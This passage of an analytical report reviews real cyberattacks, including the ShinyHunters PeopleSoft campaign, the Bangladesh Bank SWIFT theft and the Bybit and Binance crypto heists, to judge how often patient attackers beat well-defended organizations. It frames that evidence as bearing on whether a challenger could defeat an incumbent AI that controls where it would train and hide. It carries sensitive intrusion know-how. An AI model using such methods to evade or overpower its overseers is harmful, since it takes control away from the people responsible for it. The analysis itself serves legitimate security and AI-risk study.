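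On 25 September, Mandiant reported that ShinyHunters had returned to attack organizations that had used workarounds instead of patching (Greig, 2026, *ShinyHunters exploiting workarounds for Oracle PeopleSoft bug, Mandiant warns*). The hackers had written the address of the vulnerable component in an equivalent form, which many firewalls missed because they compared it letter by letter with the address on their block list. The PeopleSoft server translated it back and opened the component. Mandiant found that the hackers had planted remote-control tools on dozens of systems in fields from healthcare to government.

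The patch still worked, as TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers are going after Oracle systems once again* (2026) reported. The second wave is weak evidence that ShinyHunters could beat a well-defended organization, because the victims had been told of a critical flaw 107 days earlier and were still relying on a firewall rule as a stopgap. Some of them probably believed the rule had solved the problem and so didn't hurry to install the patch.

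Delays of this length are common. The EU's cybersecurity agency found that 45 percent of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) of 15 November. Attackers can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within days, sometimes hours. These providers run systems for other companies, so one slow provider can expose many clients.

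Better stopgaps may help. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) of 29 November described Shirudo, a free tool from OpenAI and Cisco that protects Linux systems while their owners work on a patch. It blocks the behaviour that a flaw depends on, which should be harder to evade than a rule that matches the text of a request. But an organization that patches late also has to look for intruders who are already inside. In the September wave, the hackers installed software that stole saved passwords, and patching doesn't stop them from using those passwords.

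### The FBI's jobs site

On 22 September 2026, ShinyHunters replaced pictures on the FBI's recruitment website with a Pokémon character and said it had stolen the personal data of FBI staff. Much of the information that circulated afterwards came from the group.

The FBI confirmed little. It first said only that it was aware of claims of unauthorized activity and was investigating (Greig, 2026, *FBI investigating alleged ShinyHunters breach of its jobs site*). In October its director, Kash Patel, said that the breach "occurred on a platform managed by a third-party vendor" (KSL, *FBI arrests suspect in ShinyHunters hack of the bureau's jobs portal*). In an internal memo, the FBI treated every employee as potentially exposed, according to a New York Times report cited in SlashGear's *Authorities Send A Warning To Hackers After Arrest* (2026). That was a sensible precaution and doesn't show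 that the hackers had everyone's records.

Reporters established that at least some of the data was real. CNA's *ShinyHunters website goes offline after FBI deadline expires* (2026) recounts that Reuters found personal details, sensitive job roles, and psychiatric and medical information in a sample. The BBC reviewed part of the material and found that it appeared genuine. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that the stolen data included Social Security numbers and personal information on more than 5,000 officials.

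The larger claims come only from the group itself. It said it had more than two terabytes of data, covering almost all FBI agents and everyone who had applied for a job, and that it had got in through PeopleSoft. Reuters could not corroborate this, according to The Indian Express' *ShinyHunters hackers expanded attacks on Oracle’s PeopleSoft, Google says*, and Google's report on the September wave did not mention the FBI.

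Even the group's own accounts differ. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the hackers named the flaw that Oracle had fixed in June. SC Media's *ShinyHunters targets Oracle PeopleSoft in new campaign amid FBI attack claims* cites 404 Media for a claim that they used a PeopleSoft zero-day. If the hackers used the June flaw, the site's operator had more than three months to patch it, whereas no patch would have existed for a zero-day. SC Media noted that Google's report did not identify any previously unknown flaw.

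ShinyHunters also had a motive to exaggerate. It said it had attacked the FBI because of a public advisory from May, which warned that the group exaggerated its claims to get victims to pay. It later called the episode a "marketing campaign" and said it would never publish the data.

The breach was serious for the people in those files, who could face harassment or blackmail. It is more limited as evidence about attacking a strong defender, because the data reporters examined was about staff and the platform belonged to a supplier. The group said it had compromised several FBI systems, but the reporters' findings don't show that it reached the bureau's investigations.

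### Why the warnings did not end the method

The Cyber Safety Review Board published its report on Lapsus$ in August 2023, a month before the attack on MGM. The same year, Microsoft advised companies to require phishing-resistant MFA for every privileged account, to let users register a new MFA method only from a trusted location and a device that met company security rules, and to deny help desk staff any control over the most senior administrators' accounts. Large companies could have followed all of this advice in 2023.

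Companies kept weak logins partly because of the cost of replacing them, and the hardware is probably the smaller share of that cost. Suppose Tarn Freight buys two $30 keys for each of its 40,000 employees. That comes to $2.4 million, which a company of that size can afford. It then has to replace or adapt old applications that accept only a password, and help employees who lose their keys. If 2 percent of employees lock themselves out each year, the help desk gets 800 requests, or about three every working day. Each time, someone has to decide whether the caller is genuine. Hardware keys make the login much safer, but attackers can still target the recovery procedure, as the caller to MGM reportedly did.

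Companies can save money by protecting administrators first, and Microsoft's advice on phishing-resistant MFA covered only privileged roles. But an ordinary employee who can see customer records may not count as privileged, and ShinyHunters wanted those records. A hardware key would have stopped the fake website that fooled the Odido employee, but a caller could still have tried to talk the employee into approving a malicious program, as in the Salesforce campaign.

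Outsourcing makes these problems harder to fix because the company that would pay for better security is often not the one that suffers the breach. A help desk contractor that handles calls for a fixed fee loses money if its staff spend ten more minutes checking each caller. The client could pay for the extra time, but it first has to notice the risk and write the extra checks into the contract.

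Help desks are also hard to secure because their job is to help people, and almost everyone who calls is telling the truth. Suppose one caller in 10,000 is an impostor, and a stricter check catches every impostor but also turns away 1 percent of genuine callers. The help desk then blocks about 100 real employees for each impostor it stops. Those employees and their managers complain, while nobody notices the break-in that was prevented. A support worker judged on speed and friendliness has good reason to let a plausible caller through.

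A company can avoid relying on a support worker's judgment by having the help desk call the employee back on a number it already has. This stops a simple impostor, but Microsoft found that Octo Tempest sometimes had a victim's calls forwarded or took over the phone number. Requiring the employee to show up in person with identification is much harder to beat, though a remote employee who breaks a security key may then lose a day's work travelling to an office.

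## How does a poor, sanctioned state steal billions from financial firms?

Hackers working for North Korea steal money directly, whereas Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters mostly copied data and then demanded money for it. International sanctions cut the country off from most foreign trade and banking, and US officials say stolen funds have become a major source of money for its weapons programmes.

### Bangladesh Bank and the word "Jupiter"

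In February 2016, hackers got into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and stole the credentials it used to send payment orders. Banks send each other these orders over a messaging network called SWIFT, and they generally trust an order that comes from the right sender. Bangladesh Bank kept dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the hackers sent the New York Fed 35 orders to move almost a billion dollars from it to the Philippines and Sri Lanka. Researchers attribute the theft to a North Korean group that overlaps with Lazarus, the name security firms use for North Korea's best-known hackers.

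The New York Fed paid five of the orders, worth $101 million. Four of them, totalling about $81 million, went to a bank in the Philippines. The fifth would have sent $20 million to a supposed non-profit in Sri Lanka, but the hackers misspelled "foundation" as "fandation". Fortune (2016) reported that Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment along, noticed the error and asked about it, and the thieves never got the money.

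A coincidence saved far more money than the famous misspelling did. The hackers had addressed many of the payments to a bank branch whose address included the word "Jupiter". That was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions, so the orders got extra attention. *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist*, a Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer carried in the Daily Star, credits this coincidence with helping to stop most of the payments. It quotes a person familiar with the Fed's handling of the orders, who called it a "total fluke" that the Fed did not pay the full $951 million.

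The reporters also found warning signs that should have mattered more than the name of a tanker. The hackers formatted the orders incorrectly at first, most of the orders named individuals as recipients, and the orders looked very different from Bangladesh Bank's usual requests.

The Fed routinely screened payments for sanctions, and the address happened to match a sanctioned name. The hackers controlled only Bangladesh Bank's side of the transfers, so they could not switch off a filter in New York or stop someone at Deutsche Bank from asking about a spelling mistake. These checks were not designed to catch hackers, but they kept about $870 million from the thieves because they belonged to institutions the hackers had not broken into.

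The sending and receiving banks had much weaker defences. Finextra's *New York Fed to help Bangladesh Bank in $81 million cybercrime suit* repeats an allegation that Bangladesh Bank had no firewall and connected its SWIFT computers with second-hand $10 routers. In the Philippines, the thieves' accounts had been open for six months, with an initial deposit of $500. The Philippine bank released the money on 9 February despite requests from Dhaka to stop the payments, according to an investigators' report quoted in The Daily Star.

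The hackers fooled a very strong institution, the New York Fed, by breaking into a weak one that the Fed trusted.

### Three approvals and one display

North Korean hackers have since concentrated on cryptocurrency companies, because cryptocurrency transfers are harder to stop or reverse. A bank transfer often passes through several institutions, any of which may delay it. A cryptocurrency transfer needs only a valid digital signature, made with a secret number called a private key. Once the network has recorded the transfer, no bank can reverse it. The company that issues a currency can sometimes freeze stolen funds, but several large currencies have no issuer.

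Exchanges, the companies where people buy, sell and store cryptocurrency, therefore guard their keys carefully. They usually keep enough funds for daily withdrawals in "hot" wallets, which stay online, and the rest in "cold" wallets, which are harder to reach. Many also require several people to approve a transfer out of a cold wallet.

The hackers can attack the companies that supply the wallets. In March 2024 they compromised a Japanese wallet software firm, and in May they used that access to steal $308 million from one of its customers, the exchange DMM, according to The Record's *FBI attributes largest crypto hack of 2024 to North Korea’s TraderTraitor*. TraderTraitor is the FBI's name for this North Korean activity.

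Hackers stole from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, in a similar way nine months later. Bybit managed its cold wallet through a website run by a supplier called Safe, and at least three Bybit employees had to approve each transfer.

Safe and Mandiant's investigation found that the attack began on 4 February 2025, when the hackers compromised a Safe developer's computer. They hijacked the developer's session tokens to get into Safe's cloud systems, then altered the code of the web page where customers approved transfers.

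Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the hackers' change affected the page only when Bybit's staff tried to move money out of the cold wallet.

On 21 February, Bybit's staff began what looked like a routine transfer to a hot wallet. The altered page showed each of them the transfer they expected but sent a different instruction to their signing devices. After each signature, the page restored the original details so that the next person saw nothing odd. The signed instruction gave the hackers control of the sending wallet, and they emptied it, taking 401,347 ether (the currency of the Ethereum network) and other assets. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) put the loss at about $1.5 billion. The theft came 17 days after the hackers reached the developer's computer.

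Requiring three approvals helps most when the approvers' mistakes are independent. If each approver would miss one forged transfer in ten, all three would then miss only one in a thousand. Bybit's approvers were all looking at the same page, so once the hackers had altered it, anything that fooled the first approver would probably fool the other two. The rule would have protected Bybit against one dishonest or careless employee, but it couldn't do much about a falsified page that all three relied on.

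The signers could, in principle, have checked the request on their signing devices. Rivas and colleagues found that the altered request would have looked different there, but only in strings of data that people can't easily read. Some devices can't display this kind of request, so the user has to approve it blind. The forged request also resembled a genuine one that Bybit had approved on 14 January. The three analysts thought the signers had trusted the web page without checking the details, and that a company should expect its staff to do this.

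They suggested controls that would not depend on anyone reading carefully. Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that allowed only the kinds of transfer it needed. It could also have automatically checked each transaction against preset rules. Like the New York Fed's sanctions filter, that check would have been outside the attackers' control, even though they had altered Safe's page.

Investigators found no breach of Bybit's own systems. Fortune (2026), citing the FBI, likewise traces the theft to a developer's laptop at Safe, an outside platform. Bybit could have had excellent security on its own network and still lost the money. An intruder reached Okta through a contractor's laptop, but the Bybit theft did not even require Safe to have an account inside Bybit, only that Bybit's staff believe what Safe's page displayed.

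### Binance, from June to October 2026

Two crypto platforms, Drift and KelpDAO, suffered large thefts in April 2026. The FBI has blamed North Korea's TraderTraitor for the KelpDAO theft of nearly $300 million (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). In September hackers took more than $387 million from the exchange Bitget, which also blamed North Korea.

Then, on 29 October, hackers robbed Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the loss at about $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency transfers. Most of it left in about 20 minutes.

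Binance at first blamed one engineer's compromised laptop, then said it had found further points of entry. It published a fuller account on 3 November. That account, as told in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and Infobae's *Una entrevista de trabajo falsa, meses de preparación* (2026), describes a campaign of at least four months:

- **June.** An engineer on the wallet team, "Engineer A", searched for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered program. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. By then the hackers had learned what he did and who his colleagues were.
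- **September.** A supposed project director contacted "Engineer B" on a jobs site, where his profile mentioned Binance. He had a video interview with a fake recruiter and another with the fake chief executive of an invented company. Near the end of the second, the interviewer asked him to download a test assignment onto his work computer. It contained malware.
- **20 October.** From that computer, the hackers used an internal AI tool to take control of the computers of Engineer A and a third engineer, C. On A's they found a permission to install software on other company machines.
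- **29 October.** Working from C's computer with A's stolen credentials, they installed a program that reached the service that signs transfers for Binance's wallets.

Binance handled the June intrusion much as a security manual would recommend, but the hackers had already learned which engineer looked after the wallets, and replacing a laptop and password couldn't undo that. Four months later they got into the same engineer's computer again, this time through a colleague. It's not clear whether Binance had reviewed A's permissions after June. If he didn't need to install software on other machines every day, removing that permission might have stopped the theft or at least slowed it.

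The hackers also took their time over the theft itself. TRM Labs found that they started setting up at least 36 hours beforehand and tested their code on three wallets, according to The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026). The program that drained the main Ethereum wallet was only about 130 lines long. An executive at Immunefi, a crypto security company, told The Block that the hard part can be getting access to a system powerful enough to make such simple code devastating.

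To guard against key theft, Binance used multiparty computation, in which several computers sign a transfer together and none ever holds the whole key. Early reports found no sign that a key had leaked. But hackers don't need the key if they can make the signing system sign what they want. Bybit had split approval among several people and Binance had split the key among several machines, and in both cases the hackers attacked the step that combined the parts.

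The split key also hindered Binance's response. Binance suspended withdrawals when it saw the large transfers, but the transfers continued because the hackers' authorizations were already on the blockchain and did not depend on Binance's withdrawal system. To cancel the authorizations, Binance had to send its own transactions, which required a special procedure because it had no single key to sign with. Meanwhile, according to the analysis firm Elliptic, the hackers kept taking customers' new deposits as they arrived.

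Binance says it blocked 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of which used similar tricks. That figure and the account of the cause both come from the victim. Binance called its report preliminary, said independent investigators would do further reviews, and left out some technical details so other criminals couldn't copy them. One important omission is how an AI tool on one employee's computer could give someone control of two others. Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, apologized for the breach in an interview on 2 December. Coin Insider's *Binance Co-CEO Apologizes for Hack, SAFU Timeline Unclear* reports what he said about reserves and frozen funds, but nothing new about the cause.

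### The attribution and the denial

On 31 October, two days after the theft, the FBI said North Korea "was responsible for the theft of more than $6 billion" and again used the name TraderTraitor (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). *What is TraderTraitor?* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that an 11-country group monitoring sanctions against North Korea describes TraderTraitor as a state-sponsored unit that came out of the country's spy agency and whose job is to steal cryptocurrency.

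On 3 November, Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation a "grave political provocation". She said the US was trying to damage her country's image and suggested that Washington might profit from the recovered cryptocurrency, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026). North Korea has denied similar accusations for years. President Trump was less definite than the FBI, saying on the day of its announcement that "we don't know if it's North Korea".

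The attribution is probably right. Elliptic, Chainalysis and TRM Labs, which trace cryptocurrency payments, all reached the same conclusion before the FBI announced its own. TRM pointed to similarities with earlier North Korean thefts, including how the hackers funded their preparations and how early they began. Chainalysis found links between the stolen money and the proceeds of the Bitget theft.

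The three firms' agreement is a bit weaker as evidence than three separate confirmations, since all three were reading the same public ledgers. Another group could also imitate known habits. Elliptic warned that the overlap with Bitget involved only a small portion of the Binance money and did not prove that the same people were responsible. Binance's report didn't settle who did it either, because it only cited the FBI on that question. The FBI may well have intelligence that it can't publish, but outsiders can't check it.

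### Why the totals differ

Several firms publish running totals of what North Korea has stolen, and the totals don't quite fit together.

| Firm | Period | Amount stolen | Share of all crypto theft in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | 2017 to October 2026 | $12.8 billion in 100 incidents, $7.4 billion of it in 2026 | 85 percent |
| Chainalysis | 2021 to 2026 | More than $13 billion | Nearly 89 percent |
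| CrowdStrike | 2025 only | $2.02 billion | Not applicable |

Chainalysis's total is higher than TRM's even though its count starts four years later, most likely because the firms disagree about which thefts to attribute to North Korea. Attribution is uncertain, and Chainalysis's total covers "suspected" North Korean hacks. The totals also depend on when analysts price the stolen tokens, and published figures for the Bybit theft range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion.

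Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers almost at once, in return for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that somebody freezes the money. If he is right, all of these totals measure what victims lost, and the North Korean government received less, perhaps much less. Analysts who watch the coins move from wallet to wallet for weeks afterwards are mostly watching the launderers.

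A few enormous thefts also dominate the totals. TRM attributes $9.1 billion of its $12.8 billion to five of the 100 incidents, with Binance, Bybit and the game network Ronin the largest. Chainalysis reports that the average loss per suspected North Korean attack rose from about $51 million in 2021 to about $186 million in 2026, but most of that rise seems to come from the Binance theft rather than from a general increase in the size of thefts. Dividing TRM's $7.4 billion for 2026 by that year's average gives about 40 attacks. Without Binance, the remaining 39 or so average roughly $27 million each, about half the 2021 figure. This is only a rough check because it mixes two firms' figures.

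### Whether North Korea is a weak attacker

The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* puts the country's haul from Binance at 22 percent of its 2025 gross domestic product (GDP), which implies a GDP of about $29 billion. According to The Block's *Binance*, the exchange still held $134.6 billion in reserves after the theft, more than four times that GDP.

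This comparison makes North Korea look weaker than it is, because most of an exchange's reserves belong to its customers and the exchange can't spend them on security. The relevant comparison is between the hackers' resources and the defenders'.

North Korea does rather well on that comparison. If the estimate of $400 million to $800 million for its cyber operations, cited earlier from RAND, is an annual figure, even the lower end would pay for 2,000 security specialists at $200,000 each, and North Korea surely pays its people far less than that. It reportedly selects schoolchildren with a talent for mathematics and science and gives them three to five years of specialist training, which is longer than most companies train anyone. The best reportedly go on to elite universities.

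The hackers can also be patient. The bank accounts for the Bangladesh theft were open for months before the hackers used them. At Binance, the hackers lost their foothold in June and came back in September, targeting a different employee with a more convincing story. An ordinary criminal gang might have moved on to an easier target, but a state can keep paying its hackers while they wait.

North Korea's hackers are also safe from arrest, unlike the members of Lapsus$, because they work for a government that denies the thefts and has no reason to hand anyone over. They can fail 57 times and keep trying, while a teenager would risk arrest because each failure leaves clues for the police. If Barnhart is right about the launderers, other people also take on much of the risk of handling the money.

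North Korea's hackers, then, probably weren't under-resourced in most of these cases. Safe and KelpDAO were probably much smaller than the organization attacking them, and Bangladesh Bank was allegedly using $10 routers. Binance is the most plausible exception, because a company of that size can afford a large security team. But even that attack probably took several skilled people months, which is closer to RAND's description of a serious professional operation than to a hobbyist's.

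The country's poverty need not keep its hackers short of money, because they can fund their work from what they steal. The $7.4 billion that TRM counts for 2026 is nine to 18 times the estimated annual cyber budget. Governments and companies froze almost half of the Binance money, and the launderers presumably take a large cut of the rest, but a small fraction of the total would cover the hackers' costs for years.

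These thefts are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that weak attackers often beat strong defenders. They better support the narrower claim that a patient, well-trained team can get around a control if it can keep trying after it fails. North Korea's hackers can do this because they work from a country their victims can't reach. A challenger to an incumbent AI might have no such refuge. If the AI already controls the places where the challenger would train, hide and try again, the challenger could easily get only one attempt.

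## Were the victims well defended, and how often do such attackers fail?

Binance's figure of 57 blocked attacks is unusual because companies rarely publish the attacks they stop. Taken at face value, it means North Korea's hackers got through about once in 58 attempts. The rate depends heavily on what Binance counted as an attack, since an unanswered message from a fake recruiter and a four-month campaign might each count once. For most of the other victims, outsiders have no such figure.

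### Failures that nobody reports

Outsiders usually learn of an intrusion because the hackers boast about it, stolen data turns up online or the victim has to notify its customers. None of this happens when an attack fails early, for example because a help desk worker hangs up on a suspicious caller.

The Cyber Safety Review Board used companies' public disclosures to choose which of Lapsus$'s targets to approach, so it was unlikely to approach one that had quietly kept the group out. The Board also complained of chronic underreporting. Some companies feared that if they shared details, they would lose attorney-client privilege, attract regulators or damage their reputation. These fears keep companies from reporting successful intrusions as well as failed ones. For example, the FBI had found no evidence that anyone paid Lapsus$ a ransom, but it couldn't rule out that some victims had paid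 without telling it. Even so, there are probably far more unreported failures than unreported successes, because sending a text message or making a call that leads nowhere takes so little effort.

Suppose a group attacks 100 firms and each attempt independently has a 2 percent chance of success. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so the group has about an 87 percent chance of breaching at least one firm. On average, it breaches two. Each firm had a 98 percent chance of keeping the group out, but newspapers report only the breaches, so readers conclude that teenagers can get into any company they like.

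A firm's security chief still has reason to worry because other groups are trying too. If 50 groups each make one such attempt in a year, the firm has about a 64 percent chance of at least one breach.

A challenger to an incumbent AI has only one target. With a 2 percent chance of success per attempt, it would need 35 independent attempts for a better than even chance, and attempts against a single target usually aren't independent. If the first fake login page fails because the target uses hardware keys, the next 34 will fail for the same reason. Attackers can improve with practice, as the hackers did at Binance, but that took them four months.

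Hackers also prefer easy targets, which skews the record further. Suppose that 10 of the 100 firms have poor controls and 15 percent of attempts on them succeed, while the other 90 have good controls and only 0.5 percent succeed. The overall success rate is still about 2 percent, but roughly three out of four victims are weak firms. If the hackers can tell in advance which firms are weak, perhaps by finding out which ones let suppliers log in with text message codes, they can attack only those ten, and all of their victims will be weak even though most firms are strong.

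### The same attackers at two companies

Comparing two firms that the same attackers targeted at about the same time avoids much of this problem. In July 2022, hackers texted employees of Twilio, whose software other companies use to send texts and make calls, and of Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up. The messages linked to copies of each company's Okta login page. Both companies described the attack in August, and Cloudflare said information from the hackers' server showed they were also targeting Twilio.

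Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) describes hundreds of messages to current and former employees, supposedly from the company's IT department. Some employees typed in their login details, though Twilio did not say how many. The hackers used the logins to reach internal administrative tools, and the intrusion affected 209 of Twilio's more than 270,000 customers. The hackers also added their own devices to the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for login codes.

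Twilio concluded that the same hackers had probably talked an employee into handing over a login by phone in June. It found and removed the hackers within 12 hours, but they returned with the text messages about two weeks later.

In less than a minute, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received a text linking to a fake login page, according to the company's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022). The hackers had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to notice it. Three employees entered their usernames and passwords. The page immediately sent these to the hackers and then asked for a temporary login code, which at many companies would have let the hackers in.

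Cloudflare gives every employee a hardware key instead of such codes and requires it for every application, so the fake page could not collect everything needed to log in. Cloudflare's logs showed the hackers entering correct passwords and then failing the hardware key check.

If each employee who receives such a text has about a 4 percent chance (3 in 76) of typing in a password, the chance that at least one of 76 employees will do so is about 95 percent. Training that halved the error rate would only reduce this to about 78 percent. Training is still useful, partly because trained employees report attacks, but a large company has to assume that somebody will give away a password.

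Cloudflare may have fared better than Twilio partly because it reacted quickly. Its employees began reporting the texts within about a minute, and the fake site was offline 37 minutes after the first message. Twilio published no comparable timeline. Cloudflare also promoted several of its own security products in its account of the attack, but it credited the hardware keys, which other companies make, with stopping the logins. The strongest evidence for the keys is that the hackers held three working passwords and still couldn't get in. Twilio later gave hardware keys to all its employees.

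Cloudflare added that, like Google, it had seen no successful phishing attack since it introduced the keys. This is encouraging, but it is a company's claim about its own security and covers only one kind of attack. Google still lost business records in 2025, in the campaign that persuaded employees to approve a malicious Salesforce tool. The fake Cloudflare page would also have tried to install remote-control software on the employee's computer, but no employee got that far. Cloudflare's claim that its other protections would have blocked the software was therefore not tested.

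### What the resistant organizations had in common

The Cyber Safety Review Board found much the same pattern among the organizations that Lapsus$ and related groups attacked. Hardware keys of the kind Cloudflare used worked best, and number matching was better than a simple "approve" button. The organizations that did well also installed patches systematically, trained employees to recognize this kind of attacker, and quickly noticed unusual account activity. Many used zero trust, which means checking every request for access, even one from a device already inside the network. According to the Board, these organizations either repelled the attackers completely or recovered quickly, with little lasting harm.

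Preparing for attackers to get in also mattered. Organizations that had already set up a separate way to communicate could plan their response without Lapsus$ listening in. Others had not kept a proper list of their systems, so during an attack they didn't know which ones they could safely shut down. One company found that the intruders had deleted its detection software from its cloud systems, and afterwards installed a second copy as a backup.

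Some companies saved money on equipment by letting employees work on their own computers, but intruders who had taken over a personal computer could use it to get into the company. The Board also agreed with several experts who briefed it that advanced and often expensive security products could not replace basic precautions.

The Board called some of the victims "well-defended", but it found that most organizations were not prepared to prevent these attacks. Both statements can be true if "well-defended" refers to staff and budgets rather than to controls that work when tested. Most of the targets improved their defences quickly afterwards, which suggests they could have done so earlier.

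This evidence is also limited because the Board relied on organizations that chose to talk to it, and its findings don't include how many had each control and how many of those the attackers breached. The organizations that resisted probably had several good controls at once, so it's hard to tell how much each one contributed. The Cloudflare case provides some of the missing evidence for hardware keys.

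### A government team attacks a mature organization

In 2022 a large organization that runs critical infrastructure at several sites in the United States asked CISA for a red team test, in which testers attack an organization with its permission to find out how well its defences work. CISA (2023) judged the organization's security mature. The organization regularly tested its own defences and spent money on fixing the problems it found. The test is therefore better evidence than most intrusions of how attackers fare against good defences.

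CISA's team searched more than three million internet addresses and found no easy way in, so it went after employees. It sent tailored emails to seven people, built rapport with some of them and invited them to an online meeting. Two of the seven ran the team's program on their computers. A second round of emails gave the team lasting access to a third computer.

From there the team reached a misconfigured server and then the system that manages the site's user accounts, which let it forge logins for other employees. It moved between sites and eventually took full control of the computers managed by the organization's device-management software.

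The organization had asked the team to reach two particularly sensitive systems. The team took over three computers used by people who worked with those systems but didn't get into either system. A prompt for a second login code stopped it at one, and it ran out of time at the other. CISA thought the team's plan for the second system would probably have worked.

| Part of the defence | What happened |
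|---|---|
| Systems exposed to the internet | Held. The team found no easily exploitable weakness |
| Employees | Failed. Three opened the way in over two rounds of emails |
| Passwords of 610 accounts that software uses | Held. The team could not crack any of them |
| Management of user accounts | Failed. One critical password had not changed for more than ten years |
| Smart cards for logging in | Partly failed. Many users did not have them, and the team used those accounts |
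| Second login code on a sensitive system | Held |
| Monitoring | Failed. The organization did not notice the team's activity |

In the second phase, the team tried to get caught by carrying out 13 actions that should have alarmed the defenders. Ten got no response, including creating new accounts with the highest privileges, locking administrators out of their accounts and sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside system. In response to the other three, the defenders isolated a computer that was collecting information about the network, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack.

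This is good evidence that an organization can take security seriously and still miss an intruder for three months. It is weaker evidence about teenage hackers, because a professional government team probably has more skill and patience than most of them. The team also failed to reach its targets partly because it ran out of time. A criminal group could have kept going, although each extra week would have given the defenders another chance to notice.

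CISA judged the organization mature, but only parts of it were well defended by the strict definition. Its network perimeter and multifactor authentication worked when tested, but its monitoring mostly didn't. A large organization may well have both excellent and useless controls, so whether it is "well defended" as a whole may not have a simple answer.

### Entry routes and detection times

Security companies publish yearly statistics on how intruders get in. These cover far more cases than the famous breaches, so they help check whether those are typical.

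The telecoms company Verizon publishes one of the largest collections of breach data. Its 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025 (Positive Technologies, *Verizon DBIR 2026*, 2026). Attackers began 31 percent of them by exploiting a software flaw, up from 20 percent in the previous edition (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*), and 13 percent by using stolen credentials (Underhill, *2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Software flaws had never before outranked stolen credentials in the 19 years of the series (Verizon, 2026).

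Mandiant's figures for 2025 are similar. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reported that 32 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated began with exploited flaws, 11 percent with voice phishing and 6 percent with email phishing. SecurityWeek adds that 9 percent began with stolen credentials. Another 10 percent began with access that an earlier intruder had gained. Specialists who break in often hand their access to a second group, and the median time before the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

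Intruders who talk their way past a help desk are common but not typical. A third of intrusions start with a software flaw, and in those cases the defender's employees may have done nothing wrong. Even so, Kutscher wrote that the vast majority of successful intrusions came from fundamental human and systemic failures. An unpatched flaw can be one of these. Positive Technologies reports that the organizations Verizon surveyed had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use.

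Better patching would not have stopped all of these attacks. Kutscher estimated that attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its maker issued a patch. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can heavily skew this average, but it does mean that some victims had no patch to install when the attackers arrived.

Detection was slow. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intruder was inside for 14 days before detection, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) attributed most of the rise to long-running espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. The median for those two kinds of cases was 122 days. Organizations found the first signs of an intrusion themselves in 52 percent of all cases, an improvement from 43 percent the year before, and learned of the rest from somebody else.

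These statistics count only intrusions that succeeded and were discovered. Nobody can calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many attempts failed, and the true median time inside is probably longer than 14 days because undetected intruders are left out. Ransomware shortens the median because the attackers reveal themselves when they demand money, so a short stay can mean that the attacker was fast rather than that the defender was alert.

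A falling share also doesn't show that a kind of attack has become less common. Suppose attackers exploit software flaws in 20 of 100 breaches one year and use other methods in 80. If the next year has 36 breaches through flaws and 80 through other methods, the share from other methods falls from 80 to 69 percent, even though their number hasn't changed.

The figures also can't show whether weak attackers beat strong defenders, because they break down intrusions by entry route without recording how much money the attackers had or whether the victim's controls had passed a test. Mandiant's figures cover only its own investigations, so they tend to leave out organizations that never noticed an intrusion or couldn't afford to hire such a firm.

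### How much of the record is weak controls at rich firms

As far as outsiders can tell, in nearly all the cases where the way in is known, the intruders used a weakness that better-prepared organizations had already fixed. Uber's staff could approve a login by tapping a button. Odido let one customer service login expose millions of records. ShinyHunters' victims in September 2026 had not installed a patch that had been available for months. Companies of this size could have afforded better controls, so the intrusions are embarrassing, but the attackers did not beat a strong defence.

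Even Microsoft, which has enormous resources and sells security products, can leave basic problems unfixed. In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board blamed a series of avoidable errors by the company for an intrusion into its Exchange Online email service in the summer of 2023. US officials linked the intruders to China, so the case isn't evidence that weak attackers can succeed.

A few cases are harder to explain this way. Binance caught the hackers in June, says it stopped dozens of other attacks, and still lost more than $6 billion. ShinyHunters' first PeopleSoft victims had no patch to install, though they could have kept the vulnerable component off the internet. In cases such as Rockstar, the public doesn't know which control failed, and the break-in alone doesn't show that the control was weak.

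But weak controls are so common at rich firms that they may be more than individual mistakes. CISA's volunteer tested itself regularly and still had a critical password that was more than ten years old. If nearly every large organization has a hole like this, the next target probably has one too, and calling past victims badly defended doesn't help it much. Cloudflare showed that a company can close one well-known hole and keep out attackers who rely on it. It's much less clear that any large organization has found and closed all of its holes, or that it would know if it had.

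## Why can one hole outweigh a large security budget, and when does it stop doing so?

Security people often say that a defender has to close every hole while an attacker needs only one. In the simplest mathematical model of this saying, a defender's spending makes almost no difference until it reaches an enormous level, and then it decides the outcome. So the saying doesn't imply that no budget could make a large organization safe, or that the incumbent AI would be as exposed as Uber was. Real software and organizations depart from the model in ways that sometimes help the attacker and sometimes the defender.

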